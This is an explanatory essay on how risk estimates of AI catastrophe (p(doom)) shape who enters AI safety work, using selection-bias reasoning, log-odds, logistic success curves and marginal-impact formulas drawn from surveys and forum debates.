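# Does near-certainty of AI doom keep people out of AI safety work? How futility shapes who enters the field and what it believes

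## Risk estimates, and why a field's average depends on who joins it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People often ask the researchers, policy staff and campaigners who do this work how likely an AI catastrophe is. A risk estimate, or p(doom) in slang, is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning that people survive but lose control of their future for good.

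Experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Less famous researchers disagree almost as much. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

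People who work on AI safety tend to be more worried about AI than people who don't, partly because worry brought them in. Worry may not have the same effect on people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who gives humanity a one in a hundred chance of survival might devote themselves to the work, or might see no point in it.

### What a p(doom) figure leaves open

Two people can give the same probability of doom and expect very different futures. *taboo p doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person who expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms and another who expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and life may be very good. People can also give very different figures when they largely agree. In reply to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a reader sketched a conversation between Alice, who says 90% and means disempowerment,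 and Bob, who says 5% because he takes doom to mean that everyone dies. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, so he and Alice nearly agree about it.

"Extinction" can also be ambiguous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, so an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that would kill the survivors. The 2023 question combined extinction and disempowerment, which avoids Alice and Bob's misunderstanding, but the answers don't show which of the two a respondent had in mind.

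Estimates also depend on the time period. King's list of meanings of p(doom) includes death by AI within five to ten years and death by AI within 80 to 200. The probability for the longer period must be at least as high. His list also includes probabilities that apply only if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them). A hypothetical person who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, could honestly answer 60% with that condition or 30% without it.

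For someone deciding whether to join the field, the most troublesome ambiguity in a risk estimate is what it assumes about safety work itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, dislikes the practice of trading these figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, another LessWrong post, reproduces his objections, among them that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a separate probability for each course of action people might take. The post's writer would at least separate the risk if companies build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the risk all things considered, which allows for how well humanity responds. One commenter expected that people would still quote the first number as if it were the second.

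Suppose two people both put the risk of AI doom at 90%. The first means the risk if the world carries on as it is, and expects the safety work already planned to lower it to 40%. The second has already allowed for all that work. They therefore face quite different decisions about whether to join the field.

Surveys of the field don't always ask about the same event either. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, then of MIRI, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, which covers many outcomes besides extinction.

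### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor measure of changes in risk near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 59% and going from 90% to 99% both add nine points, but the second cuts humanity's chance of avoiding doom from one in ten to one in a hundred. Odds show this difference. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

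| Risk estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.60 |

On this scale, the move from 90% to 99% (2.40 units) is slightly longer than the move from 50% to 90% (2.20 units).

The scale also suits the way evidence changes beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, evidence that is nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies the odds of catastrophe by nine. It takes one person from 10% to 50%, another from 50% to 90%, and a third from 90% to just under 99%. Each has moved by 2.20 in log-odds, although the changes in percentage points are very different.

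Averages depend on the choice of scale. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, their plain average is 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and some researchers in the 2023 survey gave exactly those answers, so surveys usually report plain averages or medians.

### Who turns up

Suppose a town council holds a meeting about speeding on the main road. Residents who think the road is dangerous attend and those who have never thought about it stay home, so a show of hands would show much more alarm than a survey of every household. This happens without anyone lying or changing their mind, because people's opinions about the road partly determine whether they attend. Statisticians call this self-selection.

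Something similar happened at Harvard in March 2026, when Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before the talk (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate among the 89 people who also answered afterwards was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

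A talk with that title would not draw a cross-section of the public, but Kestin and Soares list other differences that could have widened the gap. Their audience came mostly from outside academia, more than two years had passed, and the audience chose from bands where the researchers had written in a number. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers describe the risk in a world with little outside response. We can't tell from these figures how much of the 45-point gap is due to self-selection.

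The same reasoning applies to a field of work, and it needs a few terms. Potential entrants are everyone who could plausibly take up AI safety work, whether or not they do. Entrants are the ones who do. The entry curve gives the chance that a potential entrant enters, for each level of risk estimate. Selection bias is the entrants' average risk estimate minus the average among all potential entrants. At any risk estimate p,

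entrants at p = potential entrants at p × entry curve at p.

Only the shape of the entry curve can make the field's average differ from the population's. If higher salaries, for example, double the curve at every risk estimate, the field doubles in size but its average stays the same. If the curve is flat, selection bias is zero.

A survey of the field measures only the left-hand side of that equation, not the two factors on the right. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Of the fifty people who have joined a field, five put the risk at 1%, fifteen at 10%, twenty at 50% and ten at 90%, which gives an average of 41.1%. Each of the last three columns describes a population of 1,000 potential entrants that would have produced those fifty, with the entry curve in brackets.

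| Risk estimate | Entrants | Rising curve | Levelling curve | Falling at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 500 (1%) | 400 (1.25%) | 250 (2%) |
| 10% | 15 | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) |
| 50% | 20 | 160 (12.5%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| 90% | 10 | 40 (25%) | 100 (10%) | 250 (4%) |
| Average estimate | 41.1% | 15.1% | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| Selection bias | | 26.0 points | 18.7 points | 5.4 points |

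An observer could tell which population the fifty entrants came from by counting the people who put the risk at 90% and did not join. There are 30 of them in the first population, 90 in the second and 240 in the third, so the count would also show the shape of the curve at the top. Interviewing the entrants would not settle the question, however thorough the interviews were. But the people who did not join are hard to find, because they aren't on conference lists or in staff directories.

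The equation also assumes that people keep the estimate they arrived with, but they may not. During the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, the audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the rise came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Years among colleagues who discuss catastrophe daily could plausibly shift estimates more than one evening did, in either direction, and a survey of people already in the field reflects both that influence and the effect of who joined.

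It is also hard to find a population to compare the field with. AI researchers are the usual choice, but they are self-selected too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about what the technology can do. Kestin and Soares likewise suspect that career choice could lower AI researchers' estimates of danger. If so, the gap between safety researchers, who may have been drawn in by worry, and other AI researchers, who were drawn in by enthusiasm, exaggerates the selection bias of either group.

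Field's survey of 111 AI experts has this structure. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or about ten people at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied. He also collected ratings of agreement rather than probabilities, so his figures can't be converted into a selection bias in percentage points.

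### Being different and being wrong

Selection bias, as defined above, measures how far entrants are from the population they came from. It doesn't imply that the field's estimate is too high, because the population may be the one that is mistaken. The residents in the council's hall are more worried than their neighbours, but the road may be as dangerous as they think.

In the first population in the table, the average risk estimate is 41.1% among entrants and 15.1% among the 1,000 potential entrants. If the true risk were 40%, the entrants' average would be almost exactly right and the potential entrants' far too low. If the true risk were 5%, both averages would be too high, the entrants' by much more. The selection bias is 26 points in either case.

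People who enter AI safety might have more accurate risk estimates because they know more. Field found that the experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety research, and he suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That is possible, but people who already worry have more reason to read the literature, which would produce the same pattern. One of the correlations he reports, between knowing a central AI safety concept and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks, is also a modest 0.23.

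There is also no obvious neutral party to ask. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but he thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

The entry curve therefore affects whether the field's members are typical, not whether the field is right about AI. Few dispute that worry draws people in over the lower part of the scale. The dispute is about the top, where the three populations in the table differ most. As risk estimates approach 100%, entry could keep rising if more worry always means more entry, fall if people enter where they expect to make a difference, or stay flat if near-certain doom is no reason to stop.

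## The view that more worry always means more entry

The simplest account of who joins AI safety is that the more dangerous people think AI is, the more likely they are to work on making it safe. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would be more likely to join than someone at 50%, who would be more likely to join than someone at 10%. A weaker version allows the likelihood to level off as worry increases, but not to fall.

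### Why the curve would keep rising

One reason for this view is that the stakes grow with the probability of extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should expect AI to kill 80 million people on average, and someone who puts it at 90% should expect 7.2 billion deaths. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a year of one person's work removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is. That year would save an expected 8,000 lives by the first person's estimate and 720,000 by the second's. If both are choosing between AI safety and medicine, the second has ninety times as much reason to choose AI safety, and that reason never weakens as the estimated risk rises.

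Few people choose a career by calculating expected value, but fear could also make worried people more likely to enter the field. It's easy to leave a remote danger to others. Someone who expects AI to kill their children is more likely to read about it, go to talks and meet people who are hiring. They may also feel they can't wait, since a person who thinks humanity has five years left can't plan to join the field in ten. Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99% and works on AI safety, so near-certainty doesn't keep everyone out, though one example can't show that entry keeps rising with worry.

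People with low estimates of AI risk, meanwhile, have reason to work on something else. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, a commenter who works on long-term risks pointed out that he had never shown any ability to reason about tax policy, because he thinks the long-term future is a better use of his time. A tax specialist might wrongly conclude that his opinions aren't worth hearing. In the same way, clever people who think AI risk is small may work on other things and never show that they can reason about it.

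Other subjects seem to work like this too. A commenter under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a comparison with philosophy. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but that doesn't mean most philosophers are. People who believe in God have more reason to spend a career on arguments about God, just as people who believe in AI catastrophe have more reason to spend one on preventing it.

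### Do worried forecasters leave forecasting?

People on the same forum argued about this kind of selection in July 2023, under a post called *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist known for identifying "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well. In 2022 he helped to organise a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

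One commenter, John, wrote that people in AI safety might give high risk estimates because their money and status depend on the danger, and because people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. Someone replying to him agreed that this selection was plausible, and suggested that perhaps "only people with a P(doom) over 1% even bother becoming AI safety researchers". But the replier added that "this cuts both ways", since forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left to become safety researchers, which would make the remaining forecasters unusually calm.

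The tournament's figures allow a rough check on this reply. Three quarters of the superforecasters put the risk at 1% or less, while more than half of the AI experts put it higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of 100 forecasters was once about as worried as the experts, with 60 putting the risk above 1%. For no more than a quarter of the remaining forecasters to be above 1%, 47 of those 60 would have to leave. On these numbers, departures could explain the whole gap only if nearly four in five worried forecasters had changed career.

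That seems unlikely. Many people forecast in their spare time and could continue after taking a job in AI safety. Another commenter under *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* knew "a bunch of excellent forecasters" with much higher estimates, and cited Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record. Worry might even draw people into forecasting. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests it does, because the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism. The overlap may have been smaller in Tetlock's tournament, where 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts.

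It is also unclear how much the gap between the two groups has to do with entry into AI safety. One commenter thought that many of the tournament's AI experts had considered existential risk little more than a typical AI researcher had, but later became less sure. Another, titotal, suggested that the experts had anchored on a list of earlier estimates, mostly around 5%, that the organisers had given participants. Superforecasters may have been more willing to depart from those estimates.

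John's point about money and status led to a longer dispute. The replier thought anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers than AI safety. The answer was that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Another commenter objected that this kind of explanation is too easy to adapt, because AI developers gain from playing the risk down and the same accusation would fit people who work on nuclear war or climate change. The selection argument is almost as easy to turn around, as the "cuts both ways" reply showed, so it can't settle anything without numbers.

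John also wrote that people who *over-estimate* the risk are the ones who enter, which is a stronger claim than that entry rises with worry. If everyone's estimate is an honest guess with random error, the highest estimates will tend to be too high, so if the most worried people are the most likely to enter, the field will fill with people who over-estimate the risk. But some people may be better at spotting danger early. If the danger is real, they will enter first, and the field will fill with people who are right.

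People in the thread argued about whether those who put the chance of doom below 1% stay out of the field, which is the part of this view that is easiest to believe. Nobody discussed people who are nearly certain of doom. The claim that people at 95% are likelier to enter than people at 60% needs its own support, and so far it rests on the reasoning about stakes and fear.

### Who gives estimates, and which arguments they hear

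Selection can also affect the estimates that outsiders see. An older online exchange considered whether researchers lower their public figures to avoid sounding mad, or raise them to please an audience already worried about AI. One participant guessed that a stronger bias came from who gives an estimate at all. People who think the risk is high care enough to work out a number. Most other people don't have one, and readers would discount any they gave because they haven't studied the subject. But they haven't studied it because they don't think the risk is high, so listening to people who have studied it partly selects for high estimates. He would still listen to the specialists first, and he didn't think readers needed to correct their figures by much.

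The forum user bardoonii's collection of other people's risk estimates shows how this happens. The estimates come from podcasts about AI safety and run from 10% to 99%. Bardoonii accepts that this leaves out sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who rarely appear on those podcasts and, when they do, tend to reject the question rather than give a low number. A reader might conclude that informed people all put the risk between 10% and 99%, when many think it is close to zero.

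Surveys try to avoid this by asking a whole profession, but sceptics can still decline to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the complaint that the 2023 survey of AI researchers may have leaned towards alarm. The profession is self-selected too. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who believes this can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. That would raise their estimates of the risk, but the enthusiasm that draws people to the subject could lower them. Both effects could be real, and no one has shown which is larger.

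The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that selection acts on arguments as well as on people. People who think AI is dangerous have reason to find, improve and share arguments that it is, while those who think it is safe have little reason to spend years collecting arguments for their view. Even if good arguments were equally common on each side, people would find and repeat more of the worrying ones.

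The effect on a newcomer could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten sound arguments that AI will be catastrophic and ten equally strong ones that it won't. Each argument doubles or halves the odds, so someone who heard all twenty would end up where they began. But worried people have found eight of the arguments for catastrophe, while hardly anyone has looked for the arguments against it, and only two of those are known. A newcomer who starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and assumes these ten are the only arguments will double the odds eight times and halve them twice, multiplying them by 64. Their estimate rises to about 39%, although every argument they heard was sound.

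The field's separation from universities may make this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. One of those strengths is that universities pay people to find fault with their colleagues' arguments, whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

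In Sempere's mechanism, the supply of arguments changes people's estimates before they decide whether to join, while the entry curve describes who joins at a given estimate. The supply of arguments can therefore raise estimates even among people who never join. The two could also reinforce each other, because each worried person who enters is one more person looking for worrying arguments.

### Two simple versions of the view

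The view has two simple versions. In one, people enter if their risk estimate is above a cut-off and stay out otherwise. The suggestion that only people above 1% bother to become safety researchers uses such a cut-off, although it doesn't imply that everyone above 1% enters. In the other, the chance of entering is proportional to the estimate, so someone at 90% is nine times as likely to enter as someone at 10%.

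The cut-off follows from the reasoning about stakes, because each person has something else they could do with their career, and AI safety becomes the better choice once they think the risk is high enough. If everyone had the same alternative, everyone would have the same cut-off. In practice, someone who loves their job needs a higher estimate to leave it than someone who is bored with theirs. If cut-offs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then 10% of people with an estimate of 10% would be above their own cut-off, as would 90% of people with an estimate of 90%, which is the proportional version. Both versions can therefore describe the same kind of decision, made by people with similar alternatives in the cut-off version and varied ones in the proportional version.

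Both versions make the average estimate of doom higher in the field than among potential entrants, but neither predicts much change in entry among people with the highest estimates. With a shared cut-off of 1%, someone at 99% is no more likely to enter than someone at 5%. Under the proportional version, going from 1% to 10% makes entry ten times as likely, but going from 90% to 99% makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Someone who looked only at people above 90% would struggle to tell whether worry affected entry at all under either version.

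### What both versions assume

Both versions depend only on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, and so they assume that a worried person also thinks that work would help. The assumption is explicit in the calculation about stakes, where a year's work removes one ten-thousandth of the risk however large the risk is. If the person at 90% thinks that a year's work removes a much smaller share, because the problem is nearly impossible, their year could be worth less than that of someone at 50%.

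Fear depends on the assumption too, because someone who is afraid has a reason to join a project that might protect them but much less reason to join one they expect to fail. The comparison with philosophy of religion also fails here. Being certain that God exists is no reason to think that studying religion is pointless, but being certain of catastrophe might be a reason to think that trying to prevent it is pointless.

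People usually quote risk estimates without saying whether action could change them. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, shares Yudkowsky's complaint that p(doom) isn't tied to any course of action. He thinks this creates a sense of "fatalistic futility", as if the figure were a constant of physics, when regulation or a change in public behaviour could change it dramatically. A 90% estimate gives people a strong reason to enter the field if they believe, as Miller does, that human choices can still change the risk, but very little reason if they see it as a fact of nature.

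The assumption causes little error when estimates of doom are low. Someone whose estimate goes from 0.5% to 5% has a new reason to care about the problem and has probably not decided that it is hopeless. Someone who goes from 50% to 99% may have changed their mind because they became convinced that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that there is too little time to find out. Those are also reasons to doubt that one more researcher would make any difference.

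## The view that people enter where they expect to make a difference

Taking up AI safety work means giving up other work, so people who choose a career by how much good they could do should ask what their own work would change. The answer depends only partly on the size of the danger. On this view, people enter when they expect a large marginal impact, which is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe from their own added work. This would keep out both people who see nothing to prevent because they think AI is harmless and people so certain of catastrophe that they don't expect to prevent it.

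### The chance that you avert catastrophe

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) discusses the common complaint that people who give their careers to AI safety are falling for something like a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance that he's honest seems to justify paying. Defenders often reply that this can't be so, because the chance of doom isn't tiny.

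Thornley thinks this reply is mistaken. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you hesitate, he points out that the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%, which isn't negligible. That's true, but it's no reason to give him your wallet, because the chance that doing so affects the coin is still tiny.

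Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting doom is high enough to make AI safety work worthwhile, partly because almost everyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another forum post, points out that people routinely act on one-in-a-million risks, so acting on a small chance of making a difference isn't absurd in itself.

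One reader replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society should do. Thornley accepted that if the risk is high, a government could probably lower it, but he thought the claim that a single person could do so was much too doubtful to leave unstated. Another reader observed that tiny contributions can add up. If 10,000 people could together cut the risk by ten percentage points (an invented figure), each would contribute a thousandth of a point on average, and it would be strange for all of them to refuse because each share was small.

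The coin story shows that a person can have a tiny marginal impact on a large risk, but it doesn't show that this is true of people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 99%. Nobody can take more than one percentage point off a risk of 1%, while a risk of 99% leaves far more room for reduction, so a fall in entry among people with very high estimates needs another explanation.

### A project that is almost certain to fail

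In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character called Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Mr Topaz, who runs the company, isn't worried that people might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber asks Coral, a computer security expert, to talk to him. She says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

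Coral replies that the same help does far more for a project that already has a reasonable chance of success. She puts the odds of failure for Mr Topaz's project at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that some tactful advice could improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would still be 0.0% to one decimal place. She says it would be different if the project had a 15% chance to begin with. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would then raise its chance to 47%, a gain of 32 points, which is about 80,000 times the gain from helping Mr Topaz. She advises giving up on what nobody can save and backing a different drone company.

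Coral says that success "often" follows a curve of this kind, called logistic, in which help multiplies the odds and doesn't add percentage points. She doesn't explain why. If AI safety followed such a curve, though, near-certain failure would be a reason to spend one's effort elsewhere, even for somebody who cared a great deal about the outcome. (Some pessimists think a gain in log-odds is worth working for in itself, which leads to a different view of who should enter.)

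### Why a threshold produces a logistic curve

In an online discussion in 2022, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect this kind of curve. Christiano works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He supposed that humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research is above some threshold, and fails otherwise. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be. Someone might expect a quality of 50, on an invented scale, but think it could easily be 40 or 65.

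Christiano also supposed that these possible results follow a logistic distribution. This is a bell-shaped curve much like the familiar normal one, but with fatter tails, so that very good and very bad results are more likely. It gives the chance of missing the threshold a simple form:

log-odds of catastrophe = (threshold − expected quality) ÷ spread,

where the spread measures how uncertain the person is about the result.

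Suppose two people both expect a quality of 50, with a spread of 10. The optimist thinks the threshold is 36, so her log-odds of catastrophe are −1.4, a risk of about 20%. The pessimist thinks the threshold is 96, so his log-odds are +4.6, a risk of about 99%. Then a breakthrough raises the expected quality by 7. Both people's log-odds fall by 0.7, because the change depends on the improvement and the spread, not on the threshold. The optimist's estimate drops to about 11% and the pessimist's to about 98%.

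Christiano gave a very similar example. In it, he puts the risk at 20%, Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then have an "incredible smashing success" on a problem both men think is important. His estimate might fall to 10%, and Yudkowsky's to 98%. They would agree about how good the research was, but Christiano would think it had removed ten percentage points of risk and Yudkowsky only one.

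Another participant compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit is the same amount of progress however many dials there are, because it makes a random guess ten times as likely to succeed. The chance of guessing the combination rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred if there are three dials, but only from one in ten billion to one in a billion if there are ten, so a guess would still almost certainly fail.

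### The formula for marginal impact

This gives marginal impact a simple formula. Let p be a person's risk estimate, and suppose that their work would cut the odds of catastrophe by a small fraction k. The odds go from p/(1−p) to (1−k) × p/(1−p). Converting both back into probabilities and subtracting shows how far the risk falls:

reduction in risk = k × p(1−p) ÷ (1 − kp).

One person's k is tiny, so the last bracket is almost exactly 1 and marginal impact is about k × p(1−p). The factor p(1−p) is the chance of catastrophe times the chance of survival. It is 0.25 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. Someone at 50% should therefore expect about 25 times as much impact as someone at 1% or 99%.

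A bigger improvement makes the changes easier to see. The next table shows what happens if research halves the odds of catastrophe.

| Risk estimate before | Risk estimate after | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 59% | 41.8% | 17.2 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

Halving the odds of doom lowers its probability most for someone who starts at about 59%, whose estimate falls to about 42%. This is because a given proportional change in the odds moves the probability most near 50%, and a step this large crosses that point. A single researcher can't halve the odds. For the tiny reductions that one career might produce, the drop is largest for someone who starts at 50%.

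The stakes argument for the view that more worry always means more entry assumed that a year's work removes one ten-thousandth of the *risk*. Suppose instead that it removes one ten-thousandth of the *odds*. Here are the lives a year's work would save on average, out of eight billion, under each of these invented assumptions.

| Risk estimate | Work removes a share of the risk | Work removes a share of the odds |
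|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 7,920 |
| 10% | 80,000 | 72,000 |
| 50% | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 720,000 | 72,000 |
| 99% | 792,000 | 7,920 |

The second figure is always the first multiplied by the person's estimate of humanity's chance of survival. The two figures are almost equal for someone who puts the chance of doom at 1%, but differ by a factor of a hundred for someone who puts it at 99%. People with low estimates of doom would behave in much the same way under either assumption, so watching them couldn't show which one is right.

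### From impact to entry

If everyone had the same alternative to AI safety work, the first column of that table would give the single cut-off of the previous view, and the second would give two cut-offs. For example, if everyone could save 20,000 lives a year outside AI safety (another invented number, and an unrealistically high one), only people with estimates between about 3% and 97% would do more good in AI safety. Since people's alternatives vary, entry would rise and then fall smoothly as estimates increase, in an inverted U.

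How many people this keeps out depends on how good the alternative is. If the alternative saved 2,000 lives, the two cut-offs would be 0.25% and 99.75%, and almost nobody would be too pessimistic to join. Marginal impact always falls as an estimate of doom approaches 100%, but entry falls only once the impact is low enough that people prefer the alternative.

One commenter in another online discussion argued that people who justify working on AI safety have to assume the work can succeed, which sets "at least a soft ceiling on how doomy you can be". He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were well above that ceiling. If they were right about how hard the problem is, he said, the rational response would be to leave and do something else worthwhile. Neither has left, so they must either disagree with him about how much difference they can make or have another reason to work on the problem.

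### Does the shape of the uncertainty matter?

Christiano chose the logistic distribution partly because it makes the mathematics neat. Nobody knows whether uncertainty about alignment research follows that distribution, but the inverted U doesn't depend on it.

A person's work prevents catastrophe only if the field would otherwise have fallen short of the threshold by less than that work adds. Marginal impact is the chance of this kind of near miss. If someone's uncertainty about what the field will achieve has a single peak, results become less likely the further they are from the most likely one. Optimists expect the field to clear the threshold easily and pessimists expect it to fall far short, so both think a near miss is unlikely. People who think the threshold is close to the field's most likely result give a near miss the highest probability, and if the curve is symmetrical, they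 put the risk of catastrophe at about 50%.

The uncertainty could also be about the threshold. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt for the Global Priorities Project, describes a problem that is solved completely once people have spent a certain amount on it, and not at all before then. To someone who doesn't know that amount, the chance of success rises smoothly with spending instead of jumping from zero to 100% at the threshold. An entrant's impact depends on the gap between what the field achieves and what the problem requires, whichever of the two is uncertain. The reasoning does need the uncertainty to have one peak. Someone who thinks alignment is either trivially easy or completely impossible could put the risk at 50% and still expect to have no impact.

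How fast impact falls near 100% depends on the thickness of the tails, and the direction of this effect is easy to get backwards. A normal distribution has thinner tails than a logistic one, so impact falls much faster as the threshold moves out of reach. If research would have to turn out five standard deviations better than expected, extra work has about 1/140 as much impact under a normal distribution as under a logistic one with the same standard deviation. But that threshold implies a risk estimate of 99.99997% under the normal distribution and 99.99% under the logistic. The entry curve compares people by their estimates rather than their thresholds, so the fair comparison is between people who give the same estimate. The next table shows their marginal impact as a share of the highest possible under each distribution, and under the Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails.

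| Risk estimate | Normal (thin tails) | Logistic | Cauchy (very fat tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 64% | 35% |
| 90% | 44% | 36% | 10% |
| 99% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

At any given estimate above 50%, the fall is gentler if the tails are thin. Suppose two people both give humanity a 1% chance of avoiding doom. If the first person's distribution has thin tails, then in the few cases where the field succeeds, it probably only just succeeds, and one more researcher might make the difference. If the second person's has fat tails, success would probably come from an enormous breakthrough that clears the threshold by a wide margin with or without one more researcher, so the second person has less reason to join the field.

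*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about how fast companies should develop AI, uses a model with no threshold. It treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning a chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe within the year, and a risk of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Safety research lowers the hazard in every later month, because people can keep using what they learn from it on more powerful systems.

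The paper isn't about careers, but its formula also produces an inverted U. If a person's work cuts the total hazard, H, by a small fixed share, it reduces risk by that share multiplied by H × e^(−H), which is largest when H is 1 and the risk is 63%. Beyond that point, marginal impact falls more slowly than under the logistic curve. At 99% risk, it is still about an eighth of its peak, compared with a twenty-fifth under the logistic curve. Halving the total hazard would lower the risk from 99% to 90%, whereas halving the odds would lower it only to 98%. So a pessimist who expects many separate occasions for disaster, each of which research could make less likely, has more reason to enter than one who expects a single test that the field will almost certainly fail.

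### What one career might be worth

A few people have tried to estimate k. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites one earlier attempt, by Jordan Taylor in 2022. Taylor gave alignment researchers together a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided this by the expected number of researchers to estimate each one's impact.

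Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, pointed out that this was the average impact, not the marginal one. The first people to join a field do the most useful work, so 500 researchers should have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have of averting disaster. If, to use invented numbers, 500 researchers have a 9% chance and 1,000 have a 10% chance, the average researcher in the larger field contributes 0.01 percentage points, but the second 500 contribute only 0.002 points each. Cotton-Barratt supports the general point in *Areas of endeavour*, where he argues that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount.

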